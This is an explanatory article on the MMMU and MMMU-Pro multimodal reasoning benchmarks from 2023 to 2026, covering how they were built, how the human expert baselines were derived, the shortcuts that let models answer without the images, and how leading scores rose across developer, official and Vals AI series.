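# The rise of AI scores on the MMMU multimodal reasoning benchmark, 2023–2026

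## What does MMMU test, and who are its human experts?

MMMU, short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning, tests multimodal AI models, which take both text and images as input, on college-level questions that combine the two. Researchers, most of them at North American universities, published it in November 2023 as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can use to score and compare models. In late 2023 the best models scored between 56% and 59%. By 2026 the best scored above 88%, about level with the highest human result the researchers had recorded.

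### Aim and make-up

In *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) wanted to track progress towards "Expert AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a system that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for it in *Levels of AGI*. A system at the "Expert" level is at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. Because that definition compares machines with skilled adults, Yue and colleagues turned to the exams that colleges already use to assess such people.

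Existing benchmarks did not fit this purpose. MMLU, the best-known collection of exam questions, contained only text. Most image benchmarks covered everyday scenes, and the one most similar to MMMU, ScienceQA, drew mainly on elementary and middle school material. The model CogVLM scored 92% on ScienceQA's image questions but 30.1% on MMMU's test questions.

The benchmark has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects across six disciplines: Art & Design, Business, Science, Health & Medicine, Humanities & Social Science, and Tech & Engineering. The images come in 30 types, including diagrams, tables, paintings, sheet music, chemical structures and medical scans. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, and the rest are open questions that require a short answer such as a number. The team left out law and linguistics because it could not find enough questions in those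 fields that depend on an image.

More than 50 university students, some of them co-authors, gathered about 13,000 questions from textbooks and online material in their own fields, and wrote new ones where necessary. The team then removed duplicates, corrected formatting, and threw out the roughly 10% of problems that it judged very easy. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2024) put the total effort at more than 1,000 hours in their slides for a 2024 conference talk on *MMMU*. The collectors were also told to prefer questions whose answers are in a separate document or at the back of a textbook. This precaution reduces the risk of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It cannot rule contamination out, since the training data may include the back of the textbook too.

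The questions are split into a development set of 150, which supplies worked examples for models that need them, a validation set of 900 (30 per subject), which developers can use to check and adjust their methods, and a test set of 10,500, which was meant for the final score. For more than two years, outsiders could get a test score only by submitting a model's answers to an evaluation server. The team released the test answers on 12 February 2026, according to the news list in MMMU's code repository. Until then, the validation set was the only large set with public answers, and most published scores use it.

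Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model from 2024, scored 51.1% on validation and 44.7% on test. Part of the gap comes from the mix of subjects. Art and the humanities, where models do well, make up 27% of the validation set but 20% of the test set. Reweighting the model's test scores to the validation mix narrows the gap by about two points. Tuning on the validation set may account for some of the rest.

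### A sample question and the scoring rule

One of the sample questions in the published conference version of *MMMU* by Yue, Ni and colleagues shows a transistor circuit and asks for V<sub>CE</sub>, the voltage between two of the transistor's terminals, the collector and the emitter. The text adds only that the solver should neglect another voltage, V<sub>BE</sub>. It contains no numbers at all. The solver has to read them off the diagram and then proceed in three steps:

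1. The emitter current is the 5-volt supply divided by the 4-kilohm resistor, or 1.25 milliamps.
2. That current, flowing through the 5-kilohm resistor, uses up 6.25 volts.
3. Subtracting this from the 10-volt supply leaves 3.75 volts, which is the answer.

The team rated this question hard. A model can fail it by misreading a resistor, by not knowing how such a circuit works, or by making an arithmetic error, and the final score does not show which of these happened.

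A program scores the answers. Because models may write out their reasoning, it searches the output for key phrases, such as a number or a concluding statement, and compares what it finds with the answer key. If it finds no valid answer, it marks an open question wrong but picks a random option for a multiple-choice question. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore score close to the random-choice baseline, which is 22.1% on validation and 23.9% on test. Always choosing the most frequent option in each subject scores slightly higher, at 26.8% and 25.8%, so only scores above that level are informative.

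The headline score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. On the test set, Tech & Engineering, with 2,784 questions, therefore has almost three times the weight of Humanities & Social Science, with 947.

### The first results

GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, scored 56.8% on the validation set and 55.7% on the test set. In December 2023 the team added a validation score of 59.4% for Google's Gemini Ultra. Google had reported that score, whereas the team had run the GPT-4V tests itself.

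Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were far behind. The best in the original comparison, BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL and LLaVA-1.5, scored about 34% on the test set, no better than GPT-4 did without seeing the images (33.8%).

This has two possible explanations. One is that open models at the time made poor use of images. Several scored close to chance on image-heavy material such as geometric shapes and chemical structures, which supports this. The other is that some questions gave away too much in their wording. Text-only GPT-4 answered 82.1% of the literature questions on the test set correctly, compared with 89.3% for GPT-4V. Literature had only 112 test questions, so it had little effect on the total, but the result suggests that some questions could be answered without the image. The same group later addressed this weakness in a harder version of the benchmark.

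For most of the benchmark, though, the images mattered and were hard to replace with words. When Yue and colleagues gave text-only models a machine-written caption, or any text a recognition program could extract from the image, scores on the test set rose by less than two points.

GPT-4V's results varied widely by field, with 76.3% on the test questions in Humanities & Social Science and 41.7% in Tech & Engineering. By image type, it scored 75.9% on paintings but only 38.8% on sheet music. Its scores varied even more by difficulty, with 76.1% on the questions the team had rated easy, 55.6% on medium ones, and 31.2% on hard ones. The best open model in that comparison scored 29.4% on the hard questions, so GPT-4V's large lead nearly disappeared at that level, and neither model was much above chance.

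Annotators with subject knowledge examined 150 randomly chosen GPT-4V errors and assigned each a root cause. They attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. The rest included misread text, refusals to answer and failures to extract the answer from the output. In one perceptual error, GPT-4V was shown three ways for an adult and a child to share out oxygen masks on a plane and had to pick the picture that reconciles self-interest with concern for others. It described the right principle but chose the wrong picture because it failed to match the numbers to the drawings from left to right and top to bottom.

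These categories overlap. When a model misread an image because it lacked specialist knowledge, the annotators classified it as a knowledge error, so the perception share covers mainly basic visual mistakes.

The answer key also contains mistakes. The annotators traced 2% of the sampled errors, or about three cases, to the benchmark's own labels. If the sample is representative, faulty labels lowered GPT-4V's score by just under one point. A published example from the design questions shows what such a problem can look like. GPT-4V chose option D and the paper lists D as correct, but the case appears as an error, with an explanation that supports option A. A difference of one point hardly mattered when GPT-4V scored 56%, but it matters more for models that score near 90%.

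### The human baselines

The first version of the MMMU paper had no human scores. The team added them to the leaderboard on 31 January 2024, according to the MMMU website (*A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*), and later to the paper.

The "human experts" are 90 college seniors, three for each of the 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject. They could consult their textbooks but could not search the internet. According to the later *MMMU-Pro* paper (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), they also had to write out how they reached their answers, which made blind guessing less likely. The MMMU paper reports expert baselines of 76.2% (worst), 82.6% (medium) and 88.6% (best).

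| Discipline | Validation questions | Worst (%) | Medium (%) | Best (%) | GPT-4V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art & Design | 120 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 65.8 |
| Business | 150 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 | 59.3 |
| Science | 150 | 78.0 | 84.7 | 90.0 | 54.7 |
| Health & Medicine | 150 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Humanities & Social Science | 120 | 74.2 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| Tech & Engineering | 210 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 36.7 |
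| All | 900 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 88.6 | 56.8 |

GPT-4V was already within two points of the weakest group of students in the humanities, but in engineering it scored less than half as high as the weakest group.

MMMU's human "experts" were students near the end of a first degree, not practising professionals. One sample question shows three breast MRI images and asks for the cause of a finding, with hematoma and fat necrosis among the options. The human score on questions like this comes from undergraduates with textbooks, not from radiologists. Each student faced only one subject, though, while a model has to answer in all 30 without a textbook. The human baselines are a demanding standard for breadth but not for professional depth.

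Each human baseline on MMMU, including the "best" score of 88.6%, must combine the results of 30 students, since nobody sat more than one subject. The MMMU paper gives no rule for how the team sorted the students into baselines. However, an appendix to the later MMMU-Pro paper by Yue and colleagues breaks down the low, medium and high results by subject for 577 of the 900 questions. Accuracy rises in that order, allowing for ties, in 27 of the 30 subjects. Arbitrary labels would produce that order in about one subject in six, or somewhat more often with ties. So the "best" baseline almost certainly pools the highest scorer of the three students in each subject.

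Picking the top scorer after the fact inflates the result, because the top scorer of three is partly the luckiest. Suppose that all three students in a subject had the same true accuracy of 82.6%. On 30 questions, the sampling error of one student's score is at most

√(0.826 × 0.174 / 30) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of three such scores lies on average about 0.85 sampling errors above the true value. That gives 82.6 + 0.85 × 6.9, or about 88.5%, almost exactly the reported best. The same calculation puts the lowest of the three at about 76.7%, against a reported worst of 76.2%.

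The 6.9 points are an upper bound on the contribution of chance, because the formula includes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set of questions. All three students in a subject answered the same 30 questions, so that kind of luck moved their scores together. Chance therefore explains less of the difference between their scores than the formula suggests, and real differences in ability explain the rest. The exact split can't be worked out from the published totals.

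However the students were sorted, the three baselines average 82.5%, the mean accuracy of all 90 students. That figure, or the nearly identical medium baseline, better reflects how a college senior with a textbook performs in their own subject than the 88.6% that later comparisons often cite as the human level. The 88.6% is the composite score of 30 top scorers.

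## How does MMMU-Pro differ, and what did it reveal?

In September 2024 the MMMU team released a harder version, MMMU-Pro, to remove questions that models could answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li et al., 2024) had measured the problem six months earlier. It found that Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on the MMMU validation set from the text alone, almost twice the score for random choice. GPT-4V scored 45.1% without images and 53.6% with them, a difference of 8.5 points.

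Yue and colleagues identified two causes. Some questions hardly depend on their image. One shows a cartoon and asks which group gave the Grange its strongest support, and anyone who knows that the Grange was an American farmers' organisation can pick "Western farmers". In other questions, the options reveal the answer. A biology question asks the solver to label the five stages of infection by a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria, in a figure. Each option matches the letters A to E with the stages in a different order. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model from Meta, had no access to the image but correctly chose the option that follows the standard sequence from attachment to lysis, the bursting of the cell. A solver who knows this sequence can find the answer without the figure by assuming that its stages are lettered in order.

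### How the team built MMMU-Pro

The team started from the existing MMMU questions and proceeded in four steps:

1. Four open text-only models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8x22B) tried each question ten times without the image. If at least three of them got it right more than five times, the team removed the question.
2. From the remaining questions the team drew 1,800 at random, 60 for each of the 30 subjects.
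3. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote extra wrong options to raise the number from four to ten. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. The reviewers also threw out 70 questions with no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730.
4. Annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a photo or screenshot of it, varying the background, font and text size. In this vision-only format the model receives the picture and no typed text.

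The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the 10-option and vision-only scores. The 4-option format is used only for comparison. Some questions in the 10-option format have fewer than ten options, so random guessing scores 12.8% rather than 10%.

The filter was fairly lenient. A question that two of the four models answered correctly every time stayed in.

### Where GPT-4o lost 17 points

Every model the team tested scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on the MMMU validation set. The table gives some of Yue and colleagues' 2024 results, in per cent.

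| Model | MMMU validation | 4-option | 10-option | Vision-only | Official MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (0801) | 65.8 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 25.0 |
| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 |

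GPT-4o's score fell from 69.1% on MMMU to 51.9% on MMMU-Pro. It dropped 4.4 points on the filtered questions with their original options, another 10.7 points when the number of options rose to ten, and about 2.2 more when the vision-only score was averaged in. Filtering addressed the original complaint most directly, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the fall.

Filtering out questions that text-only models can answer seems to have removed questions that were easier for GPT-4o but not for people. On the 577 MMMU-Pro questions that come from the validation set, the medium group of students had scored 82.1%, only half a point below their score on all 900. If the removed questions had simply been easy for everyone, the 4.4-point difference would reveal little about images. The comparison between students and GPT-4o is loose, though, because GPT-4o's 64.7% covers all 1,730 questions,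 and two-thirds of those come from outside the validation set.

### How much of the drop was guessing?

More options make lucky guesses rarer, so some decline was inevitable. A simple model gives its size. Suppose GPT-4o knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. In the 4-option format, where random choice scores 24.9%,

*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.249 = 0.647,

which gives *k* ≈ 0.53. With ten options the same knowledge should produce a score of

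0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128 ≈ 0.59.

GPT-4o scored 54.0%, a drop of 10.7 points. Blind guessing explains 5.7 of those points, or about half, and the same calculation explains about two-thirds of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop. The sampling error on 1,730 questions is about 1.2 points, which is too small to explain GPT-4o's remaining five points.

One possible explanation is that the model guessed well above chance on the original questions because it could rule out some options or pick up hints like the one in the bacteriophage question. If its guesses were right 40% of the time with four options and 22% with ten, for example, that would fit both of GPT-4o's scores, with *k* at about 41%. Another possibility is that the new options include wrong answers close enough to the right one to mislead a model with only an approximate understanding. Some new options may also be defensible answers that the key marks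 wrong. The published scores cannot separate these effects.

Yue and colleagues illustrate the role of luck with a question about the minimum diameter of a copper bar. Given the three original options, GPT-4o picked the correct 35.7 mm despite faulty working. Given nine options, it calculated 55.68 mm and chose 55.7 mm. But 55.7 mm was one of the original three options, so the added ones did not cause the second error. The two runs went wrong in different ways, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of adding options.

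### Written reasoning and text inside images

The team ran each model with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one asking for step-by-step reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting), and reported the better score. Reasoning first raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in the 10-option format from 42.7% to 55.0%.

In the vision-only format, the effect of step-by-step reasoning depended on the field and the model. GPT-4o gained 14.7 points in Business and 14.5 in Tech & Engineering, but only 2.2 in Humanities & Social Science and 1.6 in Art & Design. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, gained slightly in Business, Science, and Tech & Engineering but lost in the other three fields, falling from 37.5% to 20.4% in Art & Design. Yue and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning suits fields with structured problems better than those that call for interpretation. This fits the size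 of GPT-4o's gains but does not explain why LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell sharply in Art & Design while GPT-4o improved a little. Part of the drop probably comes from how well a model handles the prompt. The researchers attribute a similar drop in VILA-1.5-40B to trouble with instructions and answer formats.

To test whether the vision-only format is harder simply because models misread the text, the team asked models to copy out the question before solving it. This made little difference. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with the instruction and 49.4% without it, and the largest gains, about three points, went to two weaker models. Reading skill also did not predict the final score well. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B transcribed the text about equally well, with 88% similarity to the original, but scored 24.0% and 38.0% respectively.

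The test has two limits. Its similarity measure counts changed characters, so one misread digit barely lowers the score but can make a calculation wrong. The prompt also asked the model to transcribe and solve the question in a single response. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model first transcribes the image without solving the question, then receives its transcript as a new text question.

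GPT-4o wrote less in the vision-only format than when it received typed text, and more of its answer described the question than analysed it. Since written reasoning helped GPT-4o in every field, shorter reasoning may also account for some of the loss. The text's appearance may matter too, since in the *VISTA-Bench* (2026) experiments, models scored nearly as well on text in an image as on typed text when the font was large or standard. MMMU-Pro's annotators deliberately varied fonts and backgrounds, so the vision-only score partly measures how well a model handles untidy presentation.

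### Shortcuts that remained

The filter could remove only questions that four models from 2024 could answer, and later models can answer more. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, mostly small, cheap versions, the original MMMU questions without images. The models averaged 51.2%, well above Gemini Pro's 42.9% two years earlier.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that MMMU-Pro has the same weakness. They posed all 1,730 questions in the 4-option format, leaving out the images without mentioning it. GPT-5.1 answered 829 correctly (48%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 (50%) and Gemini 3 Pro 772 (45%). After the same correction for guessing as above, these models could answer roughly 26% to 33% of the questions without the images. They may have memorized some of the answers, since the questions are public.

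The wording of the prompt also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower in 23 of 30 subjects. The 2024 filter likewise required models to answer even when they had replied that they needed the image, so it may have underestimated how well they could answer without it.

Asadi and colleagues then discarded every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428, a quarter of the total. The discarded share overstates how much of MMMU-Pro can be solved without images, because it includes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. When given the images, the models scored between 67% and 73% on the remaining 428 questions, so they do use them.

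The added options may also have created new shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it reached 51% on MMMU-Pro. But they pooled the standard and vision-only copies of the questions, training on one half of the data and testing on the other. If the split ignored the pairing, about half of the test questions had their other copy in the training half. A model that memorised those copies and guessed the rest would score about 56%, so the 51% is weak evidence of shortcuts in the options.

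Their result for the text-only MMLU is more convincing. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, also used a language model to expand four options to ten. Accuracy from the options alone rose slightly, from 39% to 41%, even though chance fell from 25% to 10%. Machine-written wrong answers seem to differ recognisably from the right ones. MMMU-Pro's human reviewers missed some of these clues. One architecture question offers both "post and lintel system" and "trabeated system", which mean the same thing, so a solver can rule out both.

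### The estimated human scores

Yue and colleagues derived the published human scores for MMMU-Pro from the answers students gave to the original MMMU questions in 2023, without having anyone take the new test.

| Expert baseline | MMMU validation, 900 questions (%) | 4-option, 577 questions (%) | 10-option and vision-only, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 76.2 | 75.4 | 73.0 |
| Medium | 82.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
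| Best | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.4 |

The 4-option figures match the students' real answers to the 577 questions that MMMU-Pro shares with the validation set. No student answered the other 1,153, so the comparison with models assumes that those are equally hard for people.

For the 10-option format, the team kept every answer for which a student had written out the working and treated the others as guesses. In the medium group, 532 answers had working, and 462 of them were right. Another 45 had no working, and 12 of those were right. The team counted only 4 of those 12 as correct, which lowered the number of correct answers from 474 to 466 and the score from 82.1% to 80.8%.

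The formula for this step oddly sets the chance of a lucky guess equal to the share of answers without working, 45 out of 577, which has nothing to do with the number of options. Correcting this by using the 12.8% for random choice would raise the medium score by only about 0.3 points.

A more important assumption is that new options would never have changed students' answers when they had written out their working. GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning, and its score still fell almost twice as much as blind guessing would predict. If the extra options had hurt students in the same proportion, the worst, medium and best human baselines would be about 68%, 77% and 85%. The first two would be four or five points lower than published, while the best would hardly change. People may be harder to distract than GPT-4o was, but only a new test with students could show this.

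For the vision-only format, the team reused its 10-option estimates of human performance, arguing that people combine text and pictures with ease. This is the safer assumption because students read both by eye, as on any exam paper, whereas a model receives typed text and images in different forms. A poor photo could still hide a subscript or a minus sign, and the team did not check how often that happens.

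## How far and how fast did scores rise?

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU but 51.9% on MMMU-Pro, so combining all published scores into one trend would mix progress with differences between the tests. Three series are long enough to track separately: developers' own MMMU scores, the official MMMU-Pro score, and independent results from Vals AI, a company that ran the 4-option format of MMMU-Pro on each new model. The leading score rose by about 27 points in each series, over periods of 15 to 25 months.

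Near the top of the scale, the error rate is a better measure of speed than points gained, because a model at 90% has only ten points left to gain. A rise from 60% to 80% halves the errors, and so does a rise from 90% to 95%.

### Developers' own MMMU scores

| Model | Date | MMMU validation (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | November 2023 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 59.4 | 40.6 |
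| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69.1 | 30.9 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 78.2 | 21.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.2 | 15.8 |

Developers reported all of these scores except GPT-4V's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, both at high reasoning effort.

The error rate fell from 43.2% to 15.8% in 21 months, equivalent to halving every 14 or 15 months. Score gains slowed sharply, from 18.8 points between Gemini Ultra and o1 to 6.0 between o1 and GPT-5. The slowdown looks milder in error rates, which fell by 46% and then by 28% over the same two steps. The last step in the table, from o3 to GPT-5, is 1.3 points, which is too small to mean much because the sampling error of a single score on 900 questions is about 1.2 points.

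Developers also test in different ways. AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists a November 2025 score of 80.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over five attempts at each question. A model's rank among self-reported scores therefore depends partly on its developer's choices.

Several scores for later models come from other tests, though they could be mistaken for a continuation of this table. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 82.9% for GPT-5.1, 85.9% for GPT-5.2 and 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about educational videos. Vals AI reports 83.2%, 86.7% and 87.5% for the same three models on 4-option MMMU-Pro. The two sets of scores differ by less than a point for each model, so they are easy to confuse with each other and with MMMU scores.

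Aggregator sites also introduce errors. AI Stats lists an MMMU score of 82% for a text-to-speech version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it inferred from a related model with a similar name.

### Official MMMU-Pro scores

The official score averages the 10-option and vision-only formats. Yue and colleagues measured GPT-4o's score, and OpenAI published the other three.

| Model | Release | Official MMMU-Pro (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
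|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 60.3 | 39.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78.4 | 21.6 |

GPT-5 made 55% fewer errors than GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro and 49% fewer on MMMU. MMMU-Pro, the harder test, also separated models more clearly. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in the same month, but only o3 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4.1 on MMMU and 16.1 points higher on MMMU-Pro.

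Newer MMMU-Pro scores are higher, but it is unclear whether any of them is the official average. LLM Reference, another site that collects scores, lists a Google-reported score of 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a May 2026 model, but does not specify the format.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports the highest recent scores. The three leaders in its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both at 89%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 88%.

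Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a single attempt at 1,730 questions with ten options each. The official average requires running those questions twice, once in each format, so these scores must cover only one format. If it is the one with typed text, the scores are probably slightly higher than the official averages would be. In that format, GPT-4o scored 2.1 points above its official average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 points above its own.

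Companies now also give MMMU-Pro less prominence when they present their models. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cover computer use, coding, science, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, but include neither MMMU nor MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis still runs MMMU-Pro but leaves it out of its headline index.

### Vals AI's independent scores

The longest series from a single tester is Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard (2026), which lists 93 results. The table shows a selection, dated by each model's release.

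| Model | Release | 4-option MMMU-Pro (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 64.0 | 36.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77.4 | 22.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 80.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 83.2 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 88.2 | 11.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By September 2026 | 90.6 | 9.4 |

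Vals gave each model one attempt at about 1,700 questions. It prompted the models to reason step by step and end with a line giving the letter of the chosen option, which a program then extracted. Vals set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. It limited answers to 8,192 tokens (fragments of words), or 16,384 for reasoning models. It estimates the standard deviation of a score at about one percentage point. Its result for GPT-4o is close to the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues measured in the same format with an earlier version of the model.

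The error rate fell from 36.0% to 9.4% in just under 25 months, halving about every 13 months. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, with a score of 68.8% that probably belongs to the October 2024 version, also gives a halving time of about 13 months.

The pace was uneven. OpenAI's o1 made 37% fewer errors than the August version of GPT-4o, released about four months earlier. Errors fell by only 18% over the next eight months, up to GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro then cut them by a third in November 2025, and they fell by another quarter over the next nine months or so. The early 2025 slowdown was therefore temporary, but the pace since Gemini 3 Pro has again been below the two-year average.

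High scores also became much cheaper. GLM 5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, scored 86.0%, 22 points above GPT-4o and also above GPT-5.1. It used nearly four times as many tokens per question as GPT-4o, but its price per token is about a twentieth of GPT-4o's, so each answer cost about a fifth as much.

By 1 September 2026 Vals had archived the test and stopped running it on new models. It judged the test saturated, with top scores too high and too close together to separate models. The ranking supports this judgment, as the nine models in places 4 to 12 came from four developers and scored between 88.0% and 89.1%, a range about as wide as the standard deviation of one score. Claude Fable 5.1 was only 0.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, or about 13 questions out of 1,730. Because Vals stopped testing new models, this series does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the Gemini 4 models or Claude Fable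 5.2.

Three results near the bottom of the leaderboard are hard to believe:

- Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, below the 24.9% expected from random choice. Its relatives Qwen 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 81.9% and 84.2%.
- Grok 4.5 scored 61.8%, while the earlier Grok 4.3 scored 83.1%. Grok 4.5 also took almost 12 minutes per question, the longest time on the list.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46.1%, below several much older models.

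The most likely explanation is that these test runs failed, for example because answers timed out, hit the token limit or came in a form the program could not read. A model as accurate as Qwen 3.6 Plus would get Qwen 3.5 Plus's score of 22.8% if Vals's program received usable answers to only 27% of the questions. The leaderboard includes no explanation. The outliers do not affect the record scores, but they are best left out of averages of the whole list and comparisons between generations of one developer's models.

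### How the AI Index changed its yardstick

The widely quoted gain of 18.8 points in a year comes from two editions of the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2024 edition gave Gemini Ultra's 59.4% as the best result, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported 78.2% for o1. Both scores are for the MMMU validation set. The 2025 edition put o1 4.4 points below the medium expert baseline of 82.6%. It assumed that the scores developers reported were accurate.

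Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.2% as of February 2026. The chart is titled MMMU, but its source is Vals AI, so the scores are for 4-option MMMU-Pro. The report also changed its human baseline from the medium expert to the best expert, whose score of 88.6% was 0.4 points above the model's.

| Edition | Leading model | Score (%) | Questions | Measured by | Human baseline (%) |
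|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gemini Ultra | 59.4 | MMMU validation | Developer | — |
| 2025 | o1 | 78.2 | MMMU validation | Developer | 82.6 (medium) |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 4-option MMMU-Pro | Vals AI | 88.6 (best) |

The change of data had little effect on the apparent rate of progress. Subtracting o1's score in the 2025 edition from Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the 2026 edition gives a gain of 10.0 points. On Vals's data alone the gain is 10.8. The two figures are close because o1 happened to score almost the same on both tests. Other models did not, as OpenAI's show:

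| Model | MMMU, self-reported (%) | 4-option MMMU-Pro, Vals AI (%) | Official MMMU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 60.3 |
| o3 | 82.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

These four models scored between 2.4 and 5.1 points lower in Vals's tests than on MMMU, so presenting a Vals score as an MMMU score tends to understate a model's performance on the original benchmark. There is still a case for independent data, because Stanford HAI warns that some models do worse in independent tests than their developers report.

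The change from the medium to the best human expert as the baseline mattered much more. The medium expert baseline for 4-option MMMU-Pro is 82.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored six points above it. Had the 2026 edition kept that baseline, it would have reported that models had clearly passed the human level, rather than almost reached it. The 88.6% line fits the Vals data only because the best expert baseline happens to be the same on both tests.

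The 2025 edition also reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one on MMMU by 13.5 points at the end of 2023 and by 8.1 points a year later. Stanford HAI presents this as evidence that the gap was closing, but the ratio of Chinese to American errors did not fall. The American leaders scored 59.4% and 78.2%, so the Chinese leaders must have scored 45.9% and 70.1%. The best Chinese model therefore made 1.33 times as many errors as the best American one at the end of 2023 and 1.37 times as many a year later. Both countries had cut their errors by nearly half, which shrinks the gap in points even if neither gains on the other.

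Vals's 2026 data show similar ratios, though on a different test. In February 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was 3.9 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and made 1.33 times as many errors. By September its successor, Kimi K3, was 2.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and made 1.27 times as many. If the gap narrowed at all, the change is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

### When models passed the human baselines

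Each series has its own human baselines, and those for the official MMMU-Pro score are estimates.

| Series | Worst expert | Medium expert | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation, mostly self-reported | 76.2%: o1, late 2024 | 82.6%: o3, April 2025 | 88.6%: not reached by August 2025 |
| Official MMMU-Pro | 73.0%: o3, April 2025 | 80.8%: not reached by August 2025 | 85.4%: not reached by August 2025 |
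| 4-option MMMU-Pro, Vals AI | 75.4%: o1, December 2024 | 82.1%: GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 88.6%: between June and September 2026 |

Some models only narrowly beat the medium expert. On MMMU, o3 scored 0.3 points higher, or about three questions out of 900. On Vals's test, GPT-5.1 scored 1.1 points higher, about one standard deviation, but Gemini 3 Pro beat the same baseline by more than five points later that month.

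The dates when official MMMU-Pro scores passed human level depend on how one estimates human performance. GPT-5's 78.4% is below the published medium human baseline of 80.8%, but above an estimate of about 77% that assumes the extra answer options would mislead students too.

Models have since passed the best expert in at least one of the two formats that make up the official score. The best expert's estimated score is 85.4% in each format. Artificial Analysis measured 89% for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which is higher whichever format the firm used.

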